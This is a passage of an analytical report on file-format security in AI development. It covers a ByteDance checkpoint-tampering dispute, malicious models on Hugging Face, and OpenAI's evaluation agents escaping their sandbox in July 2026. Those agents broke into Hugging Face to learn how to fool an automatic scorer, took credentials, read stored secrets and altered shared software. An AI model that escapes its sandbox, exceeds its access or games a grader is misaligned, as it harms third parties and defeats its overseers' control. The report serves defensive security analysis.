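Tian says the other intern had been taking other people's computing resources and shutting down their programs, and that complaints to the team's leader achieved nothing. He admits breaking the rules but rejects the word "poisoning". 虎嗅网's *双面田柯宇* (2026) finds this motive hard to reconcile with the colleagues' account, in which the first project affected used fewer than a hundred processors and so wasn't depriving anyone of much. The article also cautions that the colleagues' document gives only one side, and that Tian had not yet answered its detailed claims.

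Both sides have something at stake. Tian has founded a company that has raised nearly $30 million, and the colleagues' document urges his investors to check his story. Reporters at 凤凰网 looked into three of the witnesses and found that all had been interns at ByteDance and two were joint lead authors of one of the affected projects. They were therefore well placed to know what happened, but their roles don't verify the files and records they cite.

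#### Checkpoints or altered numbers?

The case came up in the debate over file formats, including in PyTorch's announcement of its new default, because Tian reportedly used tampered checkpoints among other methods. But ByteDance's notice, as quoted in the press, mentions only code, not checkpoints. According to the colleagues, the model file that caused trouble contained altered numbers.

In 凤凰网's *被字节开除的田柯宇称“模型投毒”为朴素的正义 投毒事件受害者发声反驳* (2026), victims of a model-poisoning incident say that training for LlamaGen, an image generator, kept failing until its lead author downloaded a fresh copy of a language model's weights from Hugging Face. They later concluded that someone had altered the copy on the team's shared storage. They also claim that scripts by Tian Keyu, whom ByteDance fired, replaced parts of PyTorch itself.

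If the colleagues are right, neither a restricted loader nor safetensors would have prevented this damage, since neither checks whether a file's numbers are correct. Comparing the file's checksum with the original's would have revealed the change.

The case is better evidence of the danger from inside a team. Elhage defends pickle on the assumption that colleagues can be trusted, but here the accused was a colleague with access to shared files. The former colleagues say that engineers in Beijing, Shanghai and Seattle took turns looking for the fault but made no breakthrough until July 30, because the failures looked random. That part is believable even if one doubts the rest, because training runs fail for many innocent reasons and it is hard to tell why a model has learned badly.

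### Harmful models on Hugging Face

Unlike an insider, who can tamper with files that colleagues already use, a stranger has to persuade people to download a harmful file. In May 2026 HiddenLayer, an AI security company, reported a Hugging Face repository that posed as an OpenAI release and copied OpenAI's description almost word for word. The repository included a Python script that installed password-stealing malware on Windows computers, as CSO Online's *Malicious Hugging Face model masquerading as OpenAI release hits 244K downloads* (2026) explains.

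The repository had 244,000 recorded downloads before it came down, but HiddenLayer doubted that number, according to Claw Times. Most of the 667 accounts that had "liked" the repository seemed to be automatically generated, and the download count may have been inflated too, so it is a poor guide to how many people lost their passwords. Anyone who inflated these numbers probably knew that people treat popularity as a sign of trustworthiness, as the practitioners whom Jiang and colleagues interviewed did.

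In late November 2026 the security site malspark reported that a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face had found five malicious models from two accounts. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) gives the details. (A RAT, or remote access trojan, lets an attacker control someone else's computer.) People had downloaded the five models 2,428 times, and malspark called these downloads "2400+ Victims" in its headline.

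These models could do harm only after they were loaded, if a user ran a command that the model suggested or had already given an AI agent permission to run commands. About four fifths of the downloads were of two models that became dangerous only on November 26, the day before malspark's count, so some people had an earlier version that never suggested the command. The number of victims is unknown and could be far below 2,428.

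Five in more than three million is a tiny share, but malspark checked for particular kinds of tampering in one family of files, so its result doesn't cover malicious pickles or scripts. The files were in GGUF, which doesn't use pickle, and antivirus programs and pickle scanners didn't flag them. A scanner that looks for code in the weights can't detect a model that harms people through the text it generates.

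Some reports of malware on Hugging Face don't involve models. *js-logger-pack Operator Turns Hugging Face into a Malware CDN and Exfiltration Backend* (Satou, 2026) describes a malicious JavaScript package whose operator used Hugging Face only as storage, first for the malware and later for the stolen data as well. Any site that lets people upload files can have this problem, and a safer model format wouldn't prevent it.

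### The agent that stole its own passwords

*The Agent That Robbed Itself*, a report published by the software company JFrog on November 24, 2026, revealed the clearest case of abusing the loading step. A new account had uploaded what looked like a version of Llama, Meta's language model, but the files held malicious code instead of a working model. When a computer loaded the files, the code would collect passwords and access keys from it and send them to the attacker. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarizes the findings.

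The code first ran on the computer that had made it, in a test fourteen seconds after the upload. The test sent the attacker's own secrets to Hugging Face, including a database password, a key for an AI service and a list of tasks. JFrog concluded with "high confidence" that an AI agent had built, uploaded and tested the model. The agent, called ARTEX, is designed to attack computer systems and was using OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Nobody has identified the person directing it.

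Five hours later the same account published a second malicious model, and Hugging Face's site showed no warning about it. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the attacker's repositories that day. Nine were tests, two appear to have been for storing stolen data, and the other two were the malicious models. JFrog found no sign that either model had collected anything from a real victim.

Hugging Face's response supports JFrog's finding that the repositories were malicious. The claim that an AI agent made them is based on JFrog's reading of the leaked data. The data is fairly strong evidence because an attacker has little reason to publish working passwords on purpose.

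The new defaults would have protected some users, since PyTorch's restricted loader blocks the malicious pickles in the first model. But anyone who turned on `trust_remote_code` to load that model would have run the attacker's Python code. A person who believed it was a real version of Llama might well have turned the setting on, particularly if the model wouldn't load otherwise.

#### Why nobody has a reliable count

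These cases show that people, and now AI agents, upload models meant to harm whoever loads them, but they can't show how often the attacks succeed. Outsiders can't see how often people loaded a file, let alone what it did on their computers. Victims may never notice that someone copied a password, or may not connect the theft with a model they tried a month earlier. A company that does make the connection may prefer not to announce it.

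Known cases probably also overrepresent careless attackers. JFrog could describe the ARTEX agent in detail because the agent had exposed its own secrets, and a more careful operator would have left less evidence. A small number of public cases could therefore mean that attacks are rare or that few people detect them.

Many of the reports come from companies that sell security products, such as HiddenLayer and JFrog, which also supplies some of Hugging Face's scans. malspark's report came with its own scanner, though it is open source. These researchers have the skill to find malicious models and a reason to make each discovery sound alarming. The slant is clearest in the headlines and the choice of numbers to feature, as when malspark called downloads victims. The technical findings are more reliable because the hub and rival researchers can check many of them against the files.

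### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

The July 2026 intrusion is much better documented, because both companies investigated it and outside researchers reviewed part of the evidence. On July 16, Hugging Face announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that a malicious dataset had run code on one of its dataset-processing machines. The intruder then collected credentials and moved into several internal clusters over a weekend. By the time of the announcement, Hugging Face had determined that an autonomous AI system was responsible, but did not know whose it was.

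Five days later OpenAI disclosed that the intruders were its own agents. It had been testing how well two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, could find and exploit security flaws, with some of their usual safeguards turned off. The agents escaped from the closed test environment and went to Hugging Face in search of material related to the test. They also attacked OpenAI's own research systems. OpenAI says in its technical report that it intended none of this.

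The two companies' findings support each other. OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had saved, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in. Hugging Face had also found the address of an OpenAI system in its own investigation.

OpenAI's report describes a much larger intrusion than Hugging Face's first account, which mentioned a single machine. OpenAI's agents ran code on 41 production workers, the server processes that handle datasets. They gained full control of at least one production machine, obtained passwords for internal services and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from running code on one worker to having administrator-level access in several clusters in less than 13 hours.

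The agents also used real Hugging Face users' accounts, with credentials they had found in public places. Siddiq and colleagues had warned about a similar account takeover.

#### What the agents wanted

METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that study AI risks, reviewed the agents' behavior at OpenAI's request. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that the agents had already found a way to produce answers without solving the problems as intended. Most of those that attacked Hugging Face did so to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could deceive it into accepting these answers. Media accounts commonly described the intrusion instead as an attempt to steal the answers to a test.

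The reviewers counted about 1,200 agents that had exchanged messages with one another, of which about 700 took part in the attack. Their evidence included around 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work and reasoning, which OpenAI supplied. OpenAI also limited the review to July 7–13, so the findings are detailed for the week of the attack but can't establish how the behavior developed in the preceding months.

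This dataset attack was unusual because no criminal had planned to exploit people's trust in shared files. The agents chose Hugging Face because they thought it might host something related to their task. OpenAI didn't know what they had done until a week after the attack, when an alert about activity in its own systems led it to the evidence. If the organization running the agents can miss an intrusion this large, counts of known incidents are bound to omit some.

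#### What they left alone

Hugging Face found no evidence that the intruders had tampered with public models, datasets or applications, and it verified that its published software was clean. At first it was checking whether they had reached customers' data. According to the security company Elastic, Hugging Face later reported that the only customer content they accessed was solutions to security exercises in five datasets.

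The agents changed a private code repository at Hugging Face and proposed adding the change to the company's software. OpenAI reports that the change never reached a release. Hugging Face has a strong interest in reassuring the public, since its business depends on people trusting what they download. But OpenAI's account, drawn from separate records, is consistent with Hugging Face's assurance that there is no evidence of tampering. A lack of evidence still doesn't rule out tampering, particularly when intruders have had administrator-level access.

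Commercial interests also affected the advice that followed. Hugging Face used AI to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events from the attack. The commercial models it tried first would not process the attack data, so it switched to GLM-5.2, which anyone can download. It then advised other companies to keep such a model ready. The advice is sensible, but it also suits a company whose main business is hosting downloadable models. Elastic matched each stage of the intrusion to detection rules in its own products.

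### Not a loading script after all

In its first disclosure, Hugging Face blamed "a remote-code dataset loader" and a flaw involving a dataset's configuration, both weaknesses in its dataset processing. The first sounds like a loading script, which the company had supposedly abandoned by then, so a reader could reasonably have concluded that loading scripts were still in use somewhere inside the company.

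Later accounts point to a different mechanism. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), a longer technical companion to the disclosure, appeared on July 27, and OpenAI's report followed a month later. In OpenAI's account, the agents got in through data files and metadata, the information that describes a dataset. One dataset made a server disclose some of its files, including production credentials, without running any code. In a separate attack, the loader followed instructions hidden in a dataset's configuration, which let the agents run commands.

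If a loading script had let the agents in, Hugging Face would have failed to finish removing such scripts, despite announcing that it had. According to the later accounts, the removal worked within its limited scope.

But the intrusion disproves the broader claim that, once scripts were removed, opening a dataset could no longer run a program. A dataset's configuration could still specify what the loader ran, as Hydra's `_target_` line does.

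The credentials were disclosed without any code running. A file that contains no program can still make the software reading it do something the software's owner never intended. Parquet copies and safetensors reduce this risk by giving the loader fewer kinds of instruction to handle, but a hub that accepts many formats also has to process the more complicated features of other formats. Hugging Face says it has closed the two routes by which the agents ran code. To find any other routes, its engineers would have to check what a file can make the loader do in every format the servers still accept.

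## What the practice means for developers who train AI models

Hugging Face has to be wary of the files on its servers because strangers upload them. A laboratory that trains its own models looks safer because many of the files in its training pipeline are made in-house. Its programs reopen checkpoints they saved hours earlier, and its researchers load datasets that a colleague prepared. The laboratory could reasonably see pickles and loading scripts as a problem with other people's files.

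That is harder to believe now that AI models do so much of the writing. The argument has four steps:

1. A file that can run code when it opens is tolerable if the person opening it wrote it, or has good reason to trust whoever did.
2. Inside the leading laboratories, models now write much of the code and some of the data.
3. The author of a file that the pipeline loads may therefore be a model, possibly the one that the laboratory is training or testing.
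4. Nobody can vouch for that model as they would for a colleague, so the old reason for tolerating the practice no longer covers it.

The argument doesn't require the model to be malicious. A file that runs code can also do damage by mistake.

### How well the steps hold up

The first step is the least controversial. Elhage, writing on the blog Made of Bugs, and Hugging Face, in its 2026 history of safetensors, both accept some version of it, though ByteDance's dispute with its intern suggests that trust in colleagues can also be misplaced.

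Most of the evidence for the second step comes from the companies themselves. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase in May, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in April that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, subject to engineers' approval. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) compares this with a survey of 1,149 technology professionals, who estimated that AI had written or significantly helped with 42% of their code in 2025. The laboratories are probably well ahead of most other companies, though the survey used a looser measure and covered an earlier year.

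OpenAI's figures measure how much its researchers use AI tools, not how much of their shared files the tools wrote. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's researchers use coding agents throughout the day, often several at once. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, found that the median OpenAI researcher generated more than 50 times as much text with the company's AI tools in June 2026 as in November 2025, though much of that text may never have reached a shared file.

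There is less public evidence about datasets. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* quotes Anthropic as saying it trained Claude 4 partly on data "we generated internally", which could mean data from people, models or both. OpenAI plans stronger filters for synthetic (model-generated) data in the first stage of training. This implies that OpenAI uses some synthetic data but doesn't show how much.

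A training program writes a checkpoint's weights to a file, rather than a model writing them directly, though a model may have written that program. Trusting a checkpoint therefore means trusting the program that saved it and anyone or anything able to change the file afterwards.

Models also work directly on the systems that do the training, which supports the third step. When a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs at Anthropic, an engineer gave Claude access to the computer cluster, and it found the faulty setting in about two hours. *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models*, a Reuters story on KSL, reports that about 30,000 agents were working on the company's main internal platform at any one time in August 2026. By Anthropic's measure, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development that month, up from 1%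 in March, though it didn't work fully autonomously on any of it.

OpenAI reported that agents under evaluation altered a trusted item in a shared internal software store. Other people's jobs relied on the item, but OpenAI found no evidence that any other job ran the altered version. It attributes the agents' behavior to their efforts to complete their test tasks. A safer format for model files would have made no difference, because the item was packaged software rather than a checkpoint or a dataset.

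Heavy activity by agents knocked the software store in OpenAI's research systems offline on July 4. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that agents later read 956 stored secrets and gained administrator access to part of the company's cloud infrastructure. OpenAI began rebuilding the affected cluster and its storage, and on July 25 it stopped all training of the research model mainly responsible. The company says customer data and products were unaffected.

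#### Can anyone vouch for a model?

The fourth step is the easiest to dispute. An employer can interview people, give them contracts and hold them responsible. ByteDance could at least dismiss the intern it accused and sue him. A company can't do that to a model, but it can read records of the model's work in far more detail than it could follow an employee's.

OpenAI calls the July episode an outlier. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. Instructions also seem to matter a lot. In preliminary experiments, when OpenAI gave its models the instructions and tools from its commercial coding product, the rate at which they broke into systems outside their task could fall to less than 1% of the baseline.

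Hard tasks are a normal part of research. Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta have since said their models also broke into real systems during testing. OpenAI found that it had sometimes rewarded agents in training for using methods it never intended. In one training run, agents probed systems outside their task more often as training went on.

A model in training is especially hard to vouch for as an author, because training is meant to change how it behaves. People can usually assume that a trusted colleague will behave much the same next week, but an early checkpoint's good behavior is weaker evidence of how a later one will behave.

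### Public guidance and commitments

Government advice on securing training data predates most of these figures. In May 2025, six agencies from the United States, Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, including the NSA, published *AI Data Security*. It recommends ten general practices, which include recording where data came from, checking that nobody has altered it, processing it in protected environments and controlling who can access it, but don't include choosing a safe file format.

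The agencies wrote mainly for organizations that use AI in their daily work. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) encourages defense contractors, federal agencies, and the operators of national security systems and critical infrastructure to review the advice. Most of that advice applies equally to laboratories that train models.

Some details of the agencies' guidance fit poorly when a model revises a dataset. The agencies discuss inaccurate or malicious data from third parties, and insiders or intruders who might change data after it arrives. When someone revises a dataset, they want "the person who made the change" to sign the new version digitally. A model is neither an outside supplier nor an employee, and it may be working under an engineer's account. But the agencies' definition of data integrity, which comes from a US intelligence glossary, covers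 unexpected changes by "a person or NPE" (non-person entity), so the principle already extends to software even where the instructions mention only people.

RAND, an American research institute, published a report in 2024 on a different danger, the theft of model weights. Its researchers recommended keeping the weights on a few closely monitored systems and reducing the number of people with access to them. They also described five levels of security, each meant to withstand more capable attackers, from amateurs to the most capable governments. Preventing theft isn't the same as preventing tampering, since a thief can copy a checkpoint without changing it. But the controls overlap, because a system that few people and programs can reach is harder to steal from and to alter.

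OpenAI's security plan, published in August 2026 after the intrusion at Hugging Face, is the most specific about code from models. High-risk or untrusted model code must now run in a sandbox based on virtual machines, with two separate layers of control over its network access. OpenAI is also restricting or replacing the shared services that such code can use, and building tools that use its models to test these protections regularly. The company advises against relying completely on any single control.

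The plan mixes finished changes with work in progress, and readers can't always tell which is which. OpenAI describes reviews by its own safety group and by a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Both groups know more than outsiders, but neither is as independent of the company as an outside auditor would be.

### What each measure protects

A data-only format protects the program that opens the file by keeping it from running the file author's code, though it can't stop the author from supplying wrong values. This protection matters most when the program has wider access than the author, because the author's code would run with the program's permissions.

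When a program has to run, isolation protects everything around it. Shared reinforcement-learning environments and new model designs both need code, so a data-only format can't replace isolation for them. OpenAI's sandboxes are meant to stop the code inside from affecting anything outside. The NSA and its partners recommend secure enclaves, which are protected areas of a computer, so that nothing outside can alter the data during processing. A laboratory may need both, especially if it processes valuable data with code that a model wrote.

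Records of origin help people find a bad file and work out what it affected. The agencies suggest a signed log in which users can add entries but can't rewrite old ones. They also want users to save each lasting change to the data as a new entry instead of overwriting the original, so researchers can go back to an earlier version. Checksums show whether a file has changed since its checksum was recorded, but they can't show whether the file was already bad. Where agents do much of the work, the log also needs to identify the agent and the job, not just the engineer who started the agent.

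Elhage suggests a stricter use of checksums for teams that can't give up pickle. Before running a program, they would list every pickle it is allowed to open, and Python would refuse all others. On Made of Bugs, Elhage admits that libraries could get around this. But the restriction would turn an unfamiliar problem into one of deciding which outside software to install, which companies already do, though imperfectly.

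Separate credentials limit what any one job can reach and make the logs more useful. If thousands of jobs share a password, each job has all the access the password gives, and it is hard to tell from the logs which job made a change. OpenAI had given its agents shared credentials for the internal software store, and it removed those credentials from new research jobs on July 5 and 6. This was a sensible step, but it was not enough to prevent the intrusion at Hugging Face the following weekend.

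### If laboratories run the models' code anyway

A skeptic could accept all four steps and still see little point in changing file formats. Agents at these companies write and run programs all day. If code written by a model already runs on the company's computers, it may hardly matter whether the model's files can run code too.

This is a good objection wherever the program and the file run with the same permissions. Safer formats remove very little risk there, and a laboratory would do better to improve the sandbox. But under OpenAI's plan, untrusted model code runs in a sandbox, while the programs that store and compare the results may run somewhere less restricted. The results have to leave the sandbox to be useful. If they leave as plain numbers and text, the programs outside only have to read them, whereas loading a pickle would mean carrying out its instructions, which is what the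 sandbox is supposed to prevent. So the case for data-only formats gets stronger as laboratories isolate more of their models' work.

Code also gets more scrutiny than data. At Anthropic, an automated reviewer, a version of Claude, checks every proposed change to the codebase for bugs and security flaws. The company estimates that this would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. That would be useful, but an estimate based on past bugs doesn't show how well one model would detect deliberate harm by another. Even this much review is hard to apply to a pickled checkpoint. Elhage adds that a company can review a model's code and pin the version, but its programs will often download the pickle later, when they run.

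Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people can't read code as fast as Claude writes it. If a loader accepts only data, reviewers don't need to examine every checkpoint for executable code, though they still have to check the loader itself and whether the data is right.

### Ordinary flaws and exposed passwords

The 2026 incident supports the argument less strongly than it first appears to, because OpenAI's agents relied on flaws in ordinary software and on passwords that people had left in public places. Better file formats wouldn't have fixed the flaws in OpenAI's software store or made those passwords private. OpenAI concludes that basic precautions, such as giving each program only the access it needs, are as important as ever. A laboratory that hasn't taken these precautions should probably do so before it converts its checkpoints.

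The incident shows that a model under test may alter shared systems without anyone asking it to, which the third and fourth steps depend on. It doesn't show that pickled files were the way in, so it isn't proof that safetensors would have protected OpenAI.

A related objection is that laboratories should monitor the agents instead of restricting their files. Anthropic already screens every action its agents take on its main platform. According to KSL, it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions in August, or more than 21,000. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. Such monitoring covers much more than a safer format could, because it can catch behavior that has nothing to do with files.

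It also depends on how people respond to the alerts. On June 27, about two weeks before the intrusion, an alert led OpenAI's staff to suspicious activity by agents in a test, and they decided the test could continue. OpenAI acknowledges that, in hindsight, early signs like this could have led to a quicker response. Staff who see many alerts will sometimes misjudge one, but a format that contains no instructions protects the loader even then.

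### The cost to research

Separation can slow researchers down, and they adopted pickle partly to save time. OpenAI's old test environment was also a compromise between security and convenience. Some tasks needed software packages or web pages, so the company gave agents limited access to them. It based this balance on its understanding of the threat at the time.

Tighter restrictions can also have side effects. In May 2026, OpenAI unintentionally made a task impossible by giving an agent a spreadsheet task that depended on online files in an environment with no internet access. The agent kept trying and looked for a way around the restriction. Researchers who close off a resource therefore have to spend time checking which tasks depended on it.

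Storing finished weights in a data-only format takes little effort, since they seldom need pickle's flexibility. Virtual machines and strict network rules take much more, because they affect everyday work and someone has to maintain them. That extra effort is a poor reason to reject data-only formats.

Elhage describes safetensors as a rather basic building block because it stores a flat list of named tensors, while researchers running custom experiments often want nested structures with notes attached. Someone has to write code to convert between the two.

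Coding agents make converting files much less work. Anthropic reports that in April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that greatly reduced one type of error, and that the engineer in charge estimated the work would have taken a person four years. That estimate is rough, and converting files is a different job, but both jobs are tedious and well defined. People would still have to check the converter, since a model may have written it, but only once.

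Weak separation can also slow development. When Axios reported on the incident in August, OpenAI was still pausing some of its work on models and had delayed the release of Astra, its next one. One incident isn't enough to tell whether precautions would have slowed work less overall, because the delays they cause are spread over every working day and are harder to see. Laboratories can limit those delays by being strict only about the files that other people's jobs will load. A researcher could keep pickling unfinished experiments in a sandbox, then convert anything worth keeping before moving it to shared storage.
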